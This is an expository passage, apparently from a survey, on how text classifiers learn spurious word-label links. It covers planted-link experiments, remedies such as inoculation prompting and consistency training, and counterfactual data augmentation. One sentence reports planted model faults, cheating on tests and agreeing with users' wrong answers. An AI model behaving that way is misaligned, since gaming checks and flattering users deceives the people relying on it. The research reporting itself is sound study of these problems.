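The crudest version freezes the pretrained network and trains only the final layer that turns its output into a label. Prompt tuning also freezes the network but adds a short series of trainable number lists to its input. The other two versions let everything change, at a price. One adds a penalty for moving the output for each word away from the pretrained output, measured by cosine. The other penalises changes in the parameters themselves,

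$$\sum_i\left(\theta_i - \theta_{0,i}\right)^2$$

where $\theta_i$ is a parameter and $\theta_{0,i}$ is its pretrained value.

This last penalty is like the ridge penalty, but it pulls the parameters toward their pretrained values instead of toward zero. The pretrained model already represents "movie" as similar to "film" and "awful" as similar to "terrible", so the penalty is larger for changing the meaning of "movie" than for using "awful" to classify a review.

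The table gives accuracy, averaged over three runs, on Amazon test reviews with the same planted links and on ordinary reviews that contain at least one planted word.

| Training method | Test reviews with the planted links | Ordinary reviews with a planted word |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 95.7% | 53.3% |
| Frozen network | 89.5% | 77.3% |
| Penalty on changed outputs | 92.9% | 85.7% |
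| Penalty on changed parameters | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| Prompt tuning | 94.2% | 92.9% |
| Standard fine-tuning on unfiltered reviews | 94.8% | 95.6% |

Standard fine-tuning scored 53.3%, about what a classifier would get by relying only on the planted word if ordinary reviews containing it were evenly split between positive and negative. Pretraining did not protect RoBERTa when the planted word always appeared with the same label in training. The best versions of NFL recovered almost all of the lost performance without any unfiltered data. The penalty on outputs cut the spurious score of "movie" from 67.4 to 2.3, and the penalty on parameters cut it to 4.8.

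Chew and colleagues compare these results with Deep Feature Reweighting, which keeps the fine-tuned network and retrains only its final layer, here on unfiltered reviews. It reached 88.9%, below the two best versions of NFL, even though the retraining data didn't contain the planted links. This supports their claim that the damage is partly in the representation, not only in the final layer.

NFL's results depend on the model's initial representations. Of BERT, RoBERTa and the later DeBERTaV3, those with better initial representations had smaller gaps under the same penalty. And if pretraining has placed a neutral word among insults, NFL will keep it there, as Chew and colleagues acknowledge. The strength of the penalty also matters. They tried values from 1 to 20,000 and used 15,000 throughout, after seeing that strong penalties reduced performance only a little on the biased reviews and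 improved it a lot on the ordinary ones. Someone with only biased reviews would see the loss but not the improvement, and so would find it harder to choose a value.

### Editing out one pattern at a time

Planted links make it easy to know which words to examine. Ravuru and Srivastava designed UNMASK to find natural ones, in six steps:

1. GPT-4o, a large language model, reads batches of training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text.
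2. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the code matches the description, GPT-4o rewrites faulty code, and the program merges duplicates.
3. Statistical tests on labelled texts keep the patterns that go with a label, and a ranking picks the top ten.
4. A screening test looks at texts that contain a pattern but have the other label. If the classifier wrongly predicts the pattern's usual label more often there than on texts without the pattern, the pattern goes forward.
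5. GPT-4o edits the pattern out of some texts while preserving the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B confirms that the label still fits.
6. The program compares the classifier's predictions before and after the edit.

The last comparison uses

$$\Delta p = P(\text{usual label}\mid\text{edited text}) - P(\text{usual label}\mid\text{original text})$$

Under the paper's definition, a classifier exploits a pattern if the average $\Delta p$ is below −3 percentage points and the drop is statistically significant. When the words shared by two sentences were removed, BERT's probability that the second sentence follows from the first fell by 11 to 15 percentage points on average.

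The result was very different for sentiment. Ravuru and Srivastava fine-tuned BERT on SST-2 and on IMDb reviews and found ten patterns in each dataset. Five of the SST-2 patterns and eight of the IMDb patterns appeared in enough texts to test, and BERT exploited none of them. The average change was about 0.3 percentage points on SST-2 and 0.7 on IMDb.

The patterns themselves explain much of this. Here are some from each list, with their odds ratios (the odds of the label among texts with the pattern, divided by the odds among texts without it):

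| Data | Words in the pattern | Usual label | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | stupid, crap, sucks, terrible | Negative | 6.67 |
| IMDb | laughable, stupid, crap | Negative | 5.54 |
| IMDb | superb, excellent, wonderful | Positive | 5.26 |
| SST-2 | not enough, too much, less than | Negative | 14.51 |
| SST-2 | best, terrific, perfect, stellar | Positive | 4.93 |
| SST-2 | worst, cheap, lazy | Negative | 4.62 |

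Nearly every pattern consists of opinion words. "Horror", "script" and the pronouns are absent, probably unavoidably, because the ranking in step 3 favours patterns with high odds ratios. The lowest odds ratio on the IMDb list is 4.28. In the earlier invented example, where 64% of horror reviews and 48% of the others were negative, "horror" has an odds ratio of 1.9. It would pass the minimum of 1.5 but rank too low to make the list.

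The edits also had to preserve the label. An editor can remove "terrible" from a hostile review and keep it hostile by writing "dreadful" instead, and a good classifier's prediction should barely change. Ravuru and Srivastava expected the null result for a similar reason. They believed that sentiment words correlate with the label because they are what the task measures, so a test for spurious patterns should not flag them.

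BERT evidently uses the opinion these words express, though it doesn't need any particular one of them. In the paper's own data, erasing the internal directions that encode the eight IMDb patterns lowered BERT's accuracy on IMDb from 92.1% to 72.2%. This suggests that the paper's appendix is wrong to describe these words as correlations that models have learned to ignore.

Relevant words don't always produce a null result, though. In the online comments, removing words like "idiot" and "stupid", which are surely relevant to toxicity, lowered the predicted probability of toxicity by about 67 points. Perhaps removing an insult is more likely to make the text milder than swapping one negative adjective for another.

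The sentiment result also comes from a single training run of one architecture, while the other tasks had three runs on two architectures. UNMASK therefore provides almost no evidence about whether BERT uses neutral words in film reviews. A more informative test would force such words into step 4, for example by replacing "horror" with "crime" in both positive and negative reviews without changing the verdict.

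### Restaurant reviews and ambience

Large language models can label sentiment without fine-tuning, but developers often fine-tune them for a specific purpose, and the training data can then teach them the same kind of association. Two recent studies deliberately added such an association to restaurant reviews to see what would remove it. They followed earlier work by Zhou and colleagues, who study links between labels and whole concepts, such as food or service, instead of single words. A review can mention ambience without using the word, for example by describing the lighting, so deleting a list of words wouldn't be enough to remove the concept.

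In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct, a fairly small open model, to rate reviews from 0 to 4. For training, they kept only reviews that mentioned ambience and had a rating of 3 or 4, and reviews that didn't mention it and had a rating of 0, 1 or 2. Each prompt listed the categories the review mentioned, which made the link between ambience and rating easier to learn. They reversed this link in the test data, so that reviews mentioning ambience had the lower ratings. They then averaged the accuracy over the rating levels.

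The model learned the rule. Its accuracy on the reversed reviews was well below that of a model fine-tuned on data without the planted link. The accuracies are averages over at least ten training runs.

To keep a model from learning an unwanted association, Wichers and colleagues added an instruction stating that association to every training prompt, such as "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews," and left it out during testing. The best of six such instructions recovered most of the lost accuracy, and even the worst did substantially better than training normally and adding a corrective instruction at test time. An instruction about an irrelevant category, such as shoe size, worked much less well, so the benefit doesn't come merely from changing the prompt.

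They explain the effect with a simple model. Let $T$ be how strongly the model shows the unwanted behaviour. If $T_0$ is its level before training and without the instruction, $T_s$ its level before training but with the instruction, and $T^*$ the level that the training labels reward, then the level after training, tested without the instruction, is

$$T_0 + k\,(T^* - T_s)$$

The factor $k$ says how well the effect of training carries over from prompts with the instruction to prompts without it.

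Suppose $T$ is the number of extra rating points a mention of ambience earns. The untrained model gives none, so $T_0$ = 0, while a mention earns 2 points in the labels. With no instruction, $T_s$ is also 0 and $k$ is 1, so the trained model gives the full 2 points. If the instruction makes the untrained model give 1.5 points and $k$ is 0.9, the trained model gives 0.9 × (2 − 1.5), or 0.45 points. The shoe-size instruction doesn't make the untrained model give any extra points, so with the same $k$ the trained model gives 0.9 × 2, or 1.8 points.

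This resembles how the weights change in logistic regression, where each step is proportional to the error. If the instruction already accounts for the high ratings, little error remains for the model to learn a lasting rule from. If this explanation is right, instructions that elicit more of the behaviour before training should also protect better. Across the instructions tested on the restaurant reviews, the correlation between how much of the behaviour an instruction elicited and how well it protected was 0.90.

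The remedy also worked when Wichers and colleagues planted a link to food and left out the list of categories. However, when they gave the protected model the ambience instruction at test time, it relied on the link more than a normally trained model did. The bigger limitation is that someone has to know the association in advance to write the instruction. Rewriting the reviews to the opposite sentiment doesn't require that.

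### Can a model correct itself by agreeing with itself?

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, planted the same ambience link in seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, including several versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Mistral. They then tried consistency training, which rewards a model for giving consistent answers and needs no correct labels. In one version, the model produces three answers to each prompt and trains on the one it assigns the highest probability. In another, it drafts an answer, revises it, and trains on the revision.

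Across the five methods in which the model generates its own training answers, the planted association weakened in 49.7% of 173 runs, about what chance would produce. The average change was less than four percentage points for every method. The same methods usually reduced some other planted faults, such as cheating on tests, but increased the tendency to agree with a user's wrong answers.

Africa and Mani also tested two methods that train the model to respond the same way to a prompt with and without a misleading cue. Matching the answers weakened the association in 14 of 20 runs, by an average of 13 points over all 20. Matching the internal activations strengthened it in 14 of 20 runs, by an average of 9.5 points. Twenty tosses of a fair coin would split at least this unevenly about 12% of the time, so neither result is strong evidence.

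The lack of a systematic effect makes sense because a model that has learned to give extra points for ambience will tend to do so in all three of its answers. Choosing among them therefore changes little. Revised reviews, by contrast, show the model cases in which the link between ambience and a higher rating does not hold.

### Planted and natural associations

A planted link usually has far fewer exceptions than a natural one. Every ambience review in the training data had a high rating, and every Amazon review with "movie" was negative. "Spielberg" in SST-2 has exceptions, and genre words in film reviews probably have many more. A rule that often fails helps a network less, especially if the network already represents opinion words well.

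These experiments are therefore good evidence that a strong pretrained model can learn a neutral association during fine-tuning, even when the text also contains a clear opinion. They are much weaker evidence about how often this happens with ordinary reviews, or how large the effect is. In the film-review experiment, where the associations were natural, BERT lost 5.2 points, far less than the 42 points RoBERTa lost with the planted words. The two tests differ in too many ways for a precise comparison, but one would expect the loss to be smaller with natural associations.

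A model that is only prompted to label a review hasn't trained on that collection's labels, so it can't have learned the collection's chance correlations or selection biases from them. It could still associate horror films with poor reviews, because people often write about them that way and its training text may contain many star ratings next to reviews.

Prompts can also introduce spurious associations. Wichers and colleagues gave the untrained Llama model instructions that stated a link, then compared its accuracy on reviews that fit the link with its accuracy on reviews that reversed it. Some instructions produced a clear gap. A prompt that describes a tendency in the data ("reviews mentioning ambience are usually favourable") can thus cause the same kind of error as fine-tuning on biased examples, but removing that sentence from the prompt undoes it.

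## Does training on the mixture improve accuracy on other kinds of text?

"Excellent" is praise in a review of a film, a dishwasher or a restaurant. "Horror" appears more often in negative film reviews than in positive ones, but that is no reason to expect it in negative dishwasher reviews. A classifier trained on film reviews should therefore lose less accuracy on other kinds of text if it keeps the weight of "excellent" and drops the weight of "horror".

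The word "horror" can't cause many errors on dishwasher reviews, because hardly any of them contain it. Common neutral words such as "my", "your", "will" and "even" are a bigger risk. All four had high weights in the original film-review experiment, and they could push the score of almost any text in the wrong direction.

### The 2020 comparison

Kaushik and colleagues tested their film-review classifiers on three other kinds of text: Amazon reviews from six categories (beauty, fashion, appliances, gift cards, magazines and software), Yelp reviews, and tweets from a 2017 sentiment competition. They compared classifiers trained on the combined data with classifiers trained on the same number of original reviews, about 3,400.

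| Classifier | Amazon, combined | Amazon, originals | Twitter, combined | Twitter, originals | Yelp, combined | Yelp, originals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 77.1% | 74.7% | 66.5% | 61.2% | 87.6% | 81.8% |
| Naive Bayes | 82.6% | 66.9% | 73.9% | 64.6% | 89.6% | 77.5% |
| ELMo | 78.4% | 79.1% | 70.0% | 69.5% | 87.2% | 82.0% |
| Bi-LSTM | 82.7% | 65.9% | 68.7% | 55.3% | 86.2% | 78.0% |
| BERT | 85.1% | 80.0% | 82.9% | 79.3% | 89.4% | 85.3% |

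Training on the combined data gave higher accuracy in 14 of the 15 comparisons, and the average gain over all 15 was about seven points. The exception was ELMo on Amazon reviews. The expected trade-off is clearest for BERT, whose accuracy fell by 1.7 points on ordinary IMDb reviews, where neutral words help, and rose by 3.6 to 5.1 points on other kinds of text.

However, the revised reviews differ from the originals in more than their labels. Editors often inserted plain words of praise such as "great" and "amazing", and a classifier may learn these words better from the revisions. It would then do better on tweets even if "my" and "your" kept their old weights. The comparison can't separate this effect from the benefit of relying less on neutral words.

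Naive Bayes and the Bi-LSTM gained between 8 and 17 points, while no other classifier gained more than 6. The mix of labels in the test sets seems to explain part of this difference.

### What changes when the test sets are balanced

The 2020 test sets did not contain equal numbers of positive and negative texts. In their theoretical follow-up, Kaushik and colleagues repeated the comparison on balanced sets, where guessing would score 50%. On Amazon reviews, Naive Bayes reached 78.6% with the combined data and 74.3% with the original reviews, a gain of 4.3 points, down from 15.7 on the unbalanced set.

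Balancing matters because a classifier can lean toward one label. Suppose it correctly labels a share $T$ of positive texts and a share $N$ of negative ones. If a fraction $\pi$ of the test texts are positive, its accuracy is

$$\pi T + (1-\pi)N = \frac{T+N}{2} + \left(\pi - \frac{1}{2}\right)(T-N)$$

The first term on the right is the accuracy on a balanced set. The second rewards a lean toward whichever label is more common. If 80% of the 2020 Amazon reviews were positive (an assumption, though online reviews do tend to be favourable), the following rates would reproduce both sets of published results for Naive Bayes:

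| Training data | Positive texts correct | Negative texts correct | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy with 80% positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 62.0% | 86.6% | 74.3% | 66.9% |
| Combined | 85.3% | 71.9% | 78.6% | 82.6% |

On these numbers, most of the 15.7-point gain comes from a shift toward the positive label. Raising the constant $b$ in the linear score could produce much of that shift without changing the weight of any word. Always answering "positive" would score 80% on such a set, so 82.6% would be only 2.6 points better.

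The next table compares the two papers' gains from training on the combined data. It leaves out ELMo, which the follow-up didn't test, and the Bi-LSTM, whose design changed between the papers.

| Classifier | Amazon, 2020 | Amazon, balanced | Twitter, 2020 | Twitter, balanced | Yelp, 2020 | Yelp, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | +2.4 | +4.8 | +5.3 | +3.7 | +5.8 | +3.7 |
| Naive Bayes | +15.7 | +4.3 | +9.3 | +8.7 | +12.1 | +4.0 |
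| BERT | +5.1 | +3.3 | +3.6 | +10.2 | +4.1 | +2.3 |

Balancing doesn't always shrink the gain. BERT's gain on tweets nearly tripled because its accuracy after training on the originals fell from 79.3% to 72.6%, while its accuracy after training on the combined data barely changed. The redesigned Bi-LSTM gained 2.5 points on Amazon, 7.5 on Twitter and 1.7 on Yelp, so training on the combined data gave higher accuracy in all twelve balanced comparisons. The balanced gains are a better guide to the effect on the weights. Most are between two and five points, with larger gains on tweets.

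### Replacing words with noise

The follow-up paper's noise test puts random words into the original training reviews. It adds no revised reviews, so it avoids the problem of the editors' vocabulary. If the passages that editors changed express the opinion, and the rest contains correlations with sentiment that hold only for film reviews, then noise in the edited passages should lower accuracy on other kinds of text more than noise in the rest, which could even raise it.

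The table shows the accuracy with no noise and after replacing all the words in one part or the other.

| Test texts | SVM, no noise | SVM, edited words replaced | SVM, unedited words replaced | BERT, no noise | BERT, edited words replaced | BERT, unedited words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 87.8% | 76.7% | 78.0% | 87.4% | 69.0% | 71.3% |
| Amazon | 73.2% | 46.5% | 76.9% | 76.2% | 56.1% | 61.8% |
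| Twitter | 62.5% | 50.1% | 66.4% | 76.4% | 52.6% | 58.7% |
| Yelp | 79.9% | 51.5% | 81.4% | 83.7% | 52.3% | 70.1% |

The SVM results fit both predictions. When the edited words were replaced, the SVM's accuracy fell by 11 points on IMDb and 28.4 on Yelp (the paper's text gives 28.7). The SVM had to learn from the unedited text, and it scored 27 points above chance on film reviews but barely above chance on other kinds of text. This is the most direct evidence that correlations between neutral words and sentiment don't transfer. When the unedited words were replaced instead, accuracy fell by 9.8 points on IMDb but rose by 1.5 on Yelp, 3.7 on Amazon and 3.9 on Twitter. Replacing only half of them raised accuracy on Yelp by 4.2 points.

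For BERT, only the first prediction clearly holds. Noise in the edited words lowered its accuracy by 18.4 points on IMDb and 31.4 on Yelp. But noise in the unedited words also lowered its Yelp accuracy by 13.6 points, not much less than the 16.1 points it lost on IMDb. It lost more on tweets than on IMDb.

One possible reason is that most of a review is unedited, so replacing all the unedited words destroys far more text. An SVM can still count the opinion words that remain, but BERT reads words in context and has to learn from reviews that are mostly gibberish. Replacing only 10% to 30% of the unedited words did raise BERT's Yelp accuracy slightly, to about 85%. This only weakly supports the explanation, because Kaushik and colleagues also replaced a tenth of the words that an automatic method had marked as influential for the prediction, and that raised BERT's Yelp accuracy to 88.3%. A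 little noise may help BERT almost regardless of which words it replaces.

The automatic methods are still useful as a comparison for the SVM. Kaushik and colleagues also added noise based on the words that a neural network attends to most, rather than the words people edited. Replacing the high-attention words lowered the SVM's Yelp accuracy to 75.9%, and replacing the other words lowered it to 74.4%, so the contrast between the two kinds of noise disappeared. People's edits evidently pick out something that the network's attention doesn't.

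The results are less clear-cut for a second collection, in which readers had highlighted the passages that justify the label. Replacing all the highlighted words lowered an SVM's accuracy on Yelp by 16.9 points, and replacing all the other words lowered it by 14.6. For Longformer, a network built for long texts, the paper's text reports that noise outside the highlighted passages raised accuracy on Yelp by 3.9 points, but its table shows a drop of that size, from 88.6% to 84.7%.

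### Why the two papers disagree about the SVM

The SVM's accuracy on IMDb before any noise is added is 87.8%, well above the 80.0% reported in the 2020 paper for the same 1,707 training reviews. The higher figure matches the 2020 result for 19,000 reviews, but an appendix to the follow-up also lists 80.0% for the 1,707 reviews.

A copying mistake is unlikely because the SVM's accuracy on revised reviews was 51.8%, close to the earlier result for 1,707 reviews and well below the 60.9% for 19,000. The neighbouring accuracies at low noise levels are also close to 87.8%.

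The noise test probably used the 245 reviews that the 2020 experiment set aside for choosing the classifiers' settings, rather than the 488 set aside for testing. All 42 of the SVM's accuracies on original and revised IMDb reviews in the noise test correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 245, while only about a quarter of percentages with one decimal place do. Using the smaller set could explain the difference, because a classifier tends to look better on reviews that helped to choose its settings, and accuracy varies more by chance in a smaller sample. Kaushik and colleagues don't give a reason for the difference, so this remains a guess. It would not affect the results on Amazon, Twitter or Yelp.

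### No advantage on sentence pairs

The best-known negative result comes from sentence pairs rather than reviews. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) fine-tuned RoBERTa separately on three training sets: the 8,300 original and revised pairs from the 2020 experiment, 8,300 ordinary pairs from the same source, and the 1,700 original pairs alone. They then tested each model on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs from ten other sources.

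Adding the revised pairs to the 1,700 originals helped, but no more than adding the same number of ordinary pairs. On test pairs with the irrelevant phrase "and false is not true" added to the second sentence, the model trained with revisions did worse than both the model trained on the originals alone and the one trained with extra ordinary pairs. Huang and colleagues suspect that the editors strengthened the existing link between negation and contradiction.

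The training set with revisions had 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set of the same size. A revision repeats most of its original, so it adds less new language than a fresh example does. This is also true of film reviews, and may be one reason that classifiers trained on the combined data tend to do slightly worse on ordinary IMDb reviews.

Huang and colleagues add that if editing a pair takes about as long as writing a new one, there is no obvious reason to pay for edits. Edits compare even worse on cost for sentiment, because a revised review cost $0.65, while reviews with star ratings are available by the thousand for almost nothing. A fair test for someone building a classifier on a budget would train one model on the combined data and another on 19,000 original reviews, then compare their accuracy on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp. Neither of Kaushik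 and colleagues' papers reports this test.

### Opinions that editors leave alone

Joshi and He attribute the disappointing results to the problem already seen with the word "uneven", where the classifier also gives less weight to genuine features that editors leave unchanged.

Their linear model suggests how much of the genuine signal editors must overlook before the method backfires. Each example has a label $y$ of +1 or −1. The genuine features have average $y\boldsymbol{\mu}_r$ and the spurious ones $y\boldsymbol{\mu}_s$. Both $\boldsymbol{\mu}_r$ and $\boldsymbol{\mu}_s$ have length 1, and each feature has variance 1 around its average. Editors move some of the genuine features to the average for the opposite label and leave the rest alone. Let $q$ be the squared length of the part of $\boldsymbol{\mu}_r$ that they change, which measures how much of the genuine signal the edits cover.

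At test time the spurious features have no link to the label. The error is the average squared difference between a classifier's output and that of an ideal one that uses all the genuine features and nothing else. Working through the least-squares weights gives

$$\text{originals: } \frac{1}{6} \qquad\qquad \text{combined: } \frac{1-q}{2(1+q)}$$

| Share of genuine signal edited, $q$ | Error with originals | Error with combined data |
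|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0 |

The classifier trained on the original reviews makes errors because it uses the spurious features. The classifier trained on the combined data doesn't use them, but it also doesn't use any genuine feature that editors left unchanged. By these formulas, the revisions help only if editors change at least half of the genuine signal. Joshi and He give a stricter threshold of about 0.77, but it doesn't seem to follow from their published definitions.

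They then looked for the same effect in real sentence pairs. They sorted the edits into types, such as swapping single words, inserting words, replacing phrases, and changing numbers or negations. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on 700 original pairs plus 700 edits of one type, and compared it with RoBERTa trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. The columns below show accuracy on pairs made by different types of edit.

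| Training pairs | Word swaps | Insertions | Numbers and quantities | Negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.2% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
| With word swaps | 79.7% | 68.6% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
| With insertions | 67.8% | 79.3% | 66.3% | 55.0% |
| With phrase replacements | 77.1% | 76.4% | 71.3% | 66.8% |

Training on word swaps improved accuracy on word swaps but lowered it on every other kind of text in the table. Training on insertions showed the same pattern more strongly. Training on phrase replacements generalized better, perhaps because they are a broad category that overlaps with the others.

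Results were better on yes-or-no questions about paragraphs, where training on one kind of edit didn't always lower accuracy on the others. Training on word swaps improved accuracy on every type of edit tested, by 2 to 12 points, but training on negation edits slightly lowered accuracy on word swaps and phrase replacements.

Joshi and He kept the training set at 1,400 pairs while adding one type of edit at a time, and accuracy on MNLI rose as the edits became more varied. Collecting more edits of the usual kind helped less. The revisions beat ordinary pairs only in training sets of fewer than about 2,000 examples, probably because editors kept making the same kinds of change. A stronger starting model also reduced the benefit. On MNLI, BERT did about equally well with revised and ordinary pairs (60.2% and 59.7%), while RoBERTa did worse with revised pairs (70.0%) than with ordinary ones (73.8%).

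Huang and colleagues and Joshi and He did not use sentiment data in these experiments. The mechanism should apply to any task, but the size of its effect may differ a lot. An editor can reverse the relation between two short sentences by changing one word, leaving every other relevant word untouched. A film review usually expresses its opinion in several places, and an editor has to change enough of them for the new label to fit. Editors of film reviews therefore probably change more of the genuine signal, though nobody has measured $q$ for real reviews.

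### Later tests on sentiment

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PairCFR*, repeated the sentiment comparison on the same human-revised reviews with newer models, training each one ten times. Their training sets with and without revisions were equal in size. Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *SALAD*, used RoBERTa-large, a bigger version of RoBERTa, with three runs. They don't say whether their two training sets were equal in size, so the set with revisions may have been larger. The table shows the change in accuracy from adding human revisions. SST-2 also comes from film reviews, so it mainly tests accuracy on shorter texts rather than on a new subject.

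| Model | Yelp | Product reviews | Tweets | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (Qiu and colleagues) | −1.1 | 0.0 | +1.6 | +3.2 |
| RoBERTa (Qiu and colleagues) | −1.8 | +1.4 | +2.0 | +0.4 |
| Sentence-BERT (Qiu and colleagues) | −1.9 | +3.3 | +2.0 | +0.8 |
| RoBERTa-large (Bae and colleagues) | −2.7 | −1.0 | +7.6 | +9.2 |

(The product reviews come from Amazon in the first three rows and cover food in the last.)

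Most of the gains reported in 2020 have shrunk, and on Yelp they have become losses. For the three models with ten runs each, the Yelp losses are too consistent to be chance variation between runs. The gains on tweets and SST-2 are more encouraging, but some are small compared with the spread between runs.

BERT's accuracy with the combined data was similar in the 2020 and 2024 comparisons, both on Yelp (89.4% and 89.9%) and on tweets (82.9% and 83.3%). But with the originals alone, its Yelp accuracy rose from 85.3% in 2020 to 91.0% in 2024. The test samples may differ, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that part of the early gain came from a weak baseline, which better training could improve without any revisions.

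Other methods that don't reverse any labels also did well. In Bae and colleagues' results, an old technique that randomly swaps, inserts and deletes words and substitutes synonyms beat the human revisions on all four outside test sets. It reached 95.3% on Yelp, compared with 92.2% for the human revisions. Random edits leave the link between "horror" and the label in place, so the large gains on tweets and SST-2 don't prove that broken links were the cause. For each of the three models in Qiu and colleagues' experiments, a method that looks for unusual examples among the original reviews was slightly more accurate on average on outside texts than plain training on the combined data.

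Bae and colleagues also tested human revisions for detecting sexist sentences. Accuracy rose from 49.2% to 91.8% on revised sentences, but only from 81.0% to 83.1% on a separate collection. A large improvement on revised test examples is therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy will improve on other texts.

Qiu and colleagues think the combined data can still be useful if the training procedure stops the model from concentrating on the edited words. Their method puts each original in the same training batch as its revision and adds a second objective, which rewards the model for representing texts with the same label similarly and texts with different labels differently. A review and its revision differ only in the edited words, but two unrelated reviews differ in much more, and this encourages the model to use a wider range of features. Compared with ordinary training on the combined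 data, the method raised average accuracy on the outside texts by 1.3 points for BERT, 2.2 for RoBERTa and 0.8 for Sentence-BERT. For BERT it more than recovered the loss on Yelp, but the other two models remained less accurate than when trained on originals.

When the method was applied to sentence pairs, T5 (another pretrained model) averaged 64.5% accuracy on outside test sets with four varied revisions of each original, compared with 58.6% with one revision. The training set also grew from 3,300 to 8,300 pairs, so the extra data explains some of the gain. But training on 20,000 ordinary pairs gave only 61.2%, which suggests that varied revisions can improve accuracy more than a larger number of ordinary examples.

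### When a neutral word's link holds elsewhere

Ignoring a neutral word improves accuracy on new texts only if the word's link to the label is weaker or reversed there. Kaushik and colleagues point out in their follow-up that a link between genre and sentiment learned from book reviews may fail for reviews of kitchen appliances but hold for reviews of audiobooks. If cheap horror novels often disappoint readers, they probably disappoint listeners too.

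Suppose 1,000 new reviews contain "horror", and in 200 of them the other positive and negative words cancel out. A classifier with a negative weight for "horror" labels all 200 negative, while one with no weight for it has no basis for choosing either label.

| Positive share of "horror" in the new texts | Correct with the old weight | Correct by guessing | Effect of dropping the word on all 1,000 |
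|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 (same as before) | 128 | 100 | −2.8 points |
| 0.50 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.64 (reversed) | 72 | 100 | +2.8 points |

A word that seems irrelevant in film reviews can express an opinion in other reviews. "Works" was one such word that lost its influence in the film-review experiment. In an appliance review, "it works" is praise, so the word's old positive weight would have been useful.

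Links that carry over could also explain the losses on Yelp. Qiu and colleagues suggest that Yelp reviews resemble the film reviews in their training data, which may be why their method was not always best there. The noise test gives slight support to another possible explanation, overlooked opinion words. When BERT and the SVM were trained only on the unedited parts of film reviews, both scored close to chance on Yelp, so the neutral words in those parts can't have helped much. The test isn't decisive, because a classifier that predicts the same label for nearly every review also scores near 50% on a balanced set, even if it has learned something useful.

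## Can the associations be broken without human editors?

Human editors cost $0.65 a review, and a classifier for another kind of text needs another batch of revisions. The cheaper methods use one of two strategies. An example of a negative training sentence is "a dull horror film".

Suppose the original review is "a dull horror film", labeled negative. One strategy changes the opinion and keeps the neutral words, as the editors did, adding "a gripping horror film" with a positive label. "Horror" now appears once with each label, so its presence doesn't help predict the label. The other strategy keeps the opinion and changes the neutral words, adding "a dull crime film" with a negative label. The label is now negative with or without "horror", so the word again doesn't help predict it.

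Reversing a review's opinion works even on neutral words that nobody suspected, while the other strategy needs a list of those words. But a program that reverses the opinion has to find the words that express it, and if it misses too many, the new label is wrong.

### Swapping opinion words for antonyms

Wang and Culotta automated the first strategy with a dictionary. They start with the words that a logistic regression weights heavily and try to identify the causal ones, which help determine the label. For each word, they take a text containing it and search for a text with the opposite label that is nearly the same except for a different heavily weighted word. For example, "This was an amazing book" matches "This was a boring book". With "amazing" and "boring" removed, the BERT representations of the two sentences have a similarity of 0.977. A word counts as causal if its best match scores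 above 0.95.

This procedure picked 32 words for the film reviews and 23 for the Kindle reviews, and human annotators agreed with 27 of the 32 and 19 of the 23. It could make mistakes on very short sentences. "A horror film" from a negative review and "a great film" from a positive one are identical apart from "horror" and "great", so the procedure would wrongly identify "horror" as causal.

Wang and Culotta then look up antonyms for each causal word in an online dictionary. They accept an antonym only if its weight in the first classifier has the opposite sign to the original word's. If none qualifies, they try the antonyms of the word's synonyms. "Boring" becomes "interesting", and "fantastic" becomes "unimpressive" or "inferior". The program replaces every causal word in a text and reverses the label, skipping texts that contain no causal word.

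The negative sentence "This was a free book that sounded boring to me" yields a positive one in which the free book sounded interesting. If every sentence with "free" had such a partner, the word would be equally common under both labels, but its weight only shrank from −1.41 to −0.92. By the counting argument for unequal mixtures, the weight would change this much if about one in six sentences with "free" had a partner. This estimate is rough because logistic regression doesn't follow the formula exactly.

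Wang and Culotta tested the method on the full IMDb reviews from the 2020 experiment, on single sentences from those reviews, and on Kindle sentences. For Kindle, they edited the 500 test sentences themselves. They also tried replacing the automatic word list with words people had chosen, either from the heavily weighted words (65 to 80 per dataset) or from the whole vocabulary (264 to 285).

| Revisions added to the originals | IMDb reviews, original test | IMDb reviews, revised test | IMDb sentences, original test | IMDb sentences, revised test | Kindle, original test | Kindle, revised test |
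|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 61.5% | 71.1% | 60.5% | 88.8% | 51.4% |
| Antonyms, automatic list | 74.2% | 74.4% | 68.5% | 66.0% | 86.6% | 62.4% |
| Antonyms, people choose from top words | 76.0% | 81.8% | 67.9% | 69.6% | 88.2% | 66.2% |
| Antonyms, people choose from all words | 77.3% | 85.7% | 68.5% | 72.6% | 75.2% | 72.0% |
| Human revisions | 81.8% | 86.9% | 70.5% | 76.2% | – | – |

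The paper's abstract gives a gain of 12 to 25 points on revised texts, but the fully automatic version gained 12.9, 5.5 and 11.0 points. The larger gains required people to choose the words. Choosing words is still much less work than rewriting 1,707 reviews, since accuracy levelled off after about 100 words.

The automatic version also lost 7.4 points on the original IMDb reviews, while human revisions lost nothing. The share of pairs it got entirely right minus the share it got entirely wrong rose only from 43 to 49 points, compared with 69 for human revisions. Its loss on the original reviews therefore offset most of its gain on the revised ones. A neural network did even worse, with accuracy rising from 70.0% to 73.7% on revised IMDb reviews but falling from 81.1% to 69.1% on original ones.

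The problem is probably worst in long reviews because they express an opinion in many places. If a hostile review contains ten criticisms and the list covers two, the program labels a text with eight criticisms as positive, and the classifier learns to associate all eight with positive sentiment.

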